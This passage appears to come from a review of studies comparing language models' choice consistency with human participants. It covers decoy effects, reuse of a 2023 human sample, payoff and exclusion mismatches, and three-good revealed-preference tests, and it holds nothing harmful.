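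These shifts seldom change the final choice unless the model is nearly indifferent, so a test made up of easy choices would miss this weakness. Suppose that adding a useless option reduces the gap between two others by 1 on the logit scale. If the gap was 4, the chance of picking the better one over the other falls from 98% to 95%. If it was 0.5, the chance falls from 62% to 38% and the model's usual choice reverses.

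Only testing people would show whether they do better on these menus. Matching the conditions would be hard, because a model that answers in a single token has no room to reason. Buchanan and Foster liken such answers to people's quick, intuitive judgments. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models widely violated the axioms of expected utility theory but complied much better when they used extra reasoning. A fair human counterpart to the single-token test might be a snap decision rather than the roughly 18 seconds the Prolific participants had for each problem.

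### One human sample in two studies

The 2025 study compared each of the four models with the July 2023 Prolific sample on risk and on sharing, for eight comparisons in total. The models were significantly more consistent in five, Llama was significantly less consistent in one, and the other two showed no significant difference. All eight depend on the same group of about 115 people. If that group was unusually careful, every comparison understates the models' advantage, and adding more models would not correct this.

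Reusing the data also created mismatches. Under the terms in the models' prompt, each decision had a 1 in 25 chance of determining the payoff, while each decision by the people had a 1 in 3,000 chance. The people made 100 decisions of four kinds in one sitting, but each run of a model covered 25 decisions of one kind. The training data of a model released after 2023 may also have included descriptions of the original experiment.

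Reusing human data still saves money and lets researchers compare several generations of models against the same standard. A sample from mid-2023 also probably contains fewer chatbot-written answers than one collected online today. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the old sample and test a small new group using exactly the instructions the models received. If the two groups scored alike, the mismatches probably wouldn't matter much.

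*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* also used the old scores in a kind of Turing test. The researchers repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from the people, and checked which was more likely under the human distribution. All four models passed, but this is poor evidence that they choose like people. On risk, 61% of the people had a perfect score of 1, so 1 is the most common human score. A model that never contradicts itself will therefore always get a score at least as likely as that of the person it is paired with, even though 39% of people did contradict themselves.

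Exclusions also differed between the model and the human participants. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature to 0.5, it failed to give a valid answer 4.7% of the time, and at 1 it failed 9.8% of the time. They analysed only the valid answers. A person who refused to answer would have lost the fee. Dropping refusals makes sense for measuring how well the remaining choices agree, but less so if the model would be making decisions for someone who needs an answer every time. The 2025 study reviewed twelve published experiments on language models and found that only four reported how many answers were invalid.

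### Harder tests than two goods

Andrews accepts that the 2023 experiment could detect inconsistency well enough for its purposes, but points out that it used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. With three goods, a person's choices can form a circle even though no two of them contradict each other directly. This kind of contradiction can't occur with two goods, because any circle then includes two choices that directly contradict each other.

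Suppose someone goes shopping three times with 8 to spend, and each time buys two units each of two goods.

| Trip | Prices of goods A, B and C | Cost of A and C | Cost of A and B | Cost of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 (bought) | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 8 (bought) | 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 (bought) |

On the first trip, the person chose A and C over the cheaper A and B. On the second, they chose A and B over the cheaper B and C, and on the third, B and C over the cheaper A and C. No two of these choices conflict, but together they form a circle that a money pump could exploit, and their CCEI is 0.75. Someone whose only inconsistencies are circles like this would get a perfect score on any two-good test.

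People seem to find three goods harder, since only 13% of the participants in Dembo and colleagues' three-asset experiment had no violations. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports an average CCEI of 0.870 over 50 rounds for 154 people. These are probably the same participants, because the number who passed also matches.

A person can fail such a test without choosing chaotically. When Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial choices that satisfied GARP perfectly, its errors fell by 31% in predicting these people's next choice and by 17% to 18% in longer forecasts. Perfectly consistent choices therefore helped predict the choices of people who were mostly inconsistent, which would be surprising if their contradictions were large and frequent.

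Comparing models with one another also requires harder tests, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already average 1.000 on the two-good risk problems. But people can't answer thousands of budget problems as a model can, and the number of decisions affects the score. A comparison with people would therefore have to give the model as many budgets as each person, perhaps the 50 three-asset rounds that those 154 people completed.
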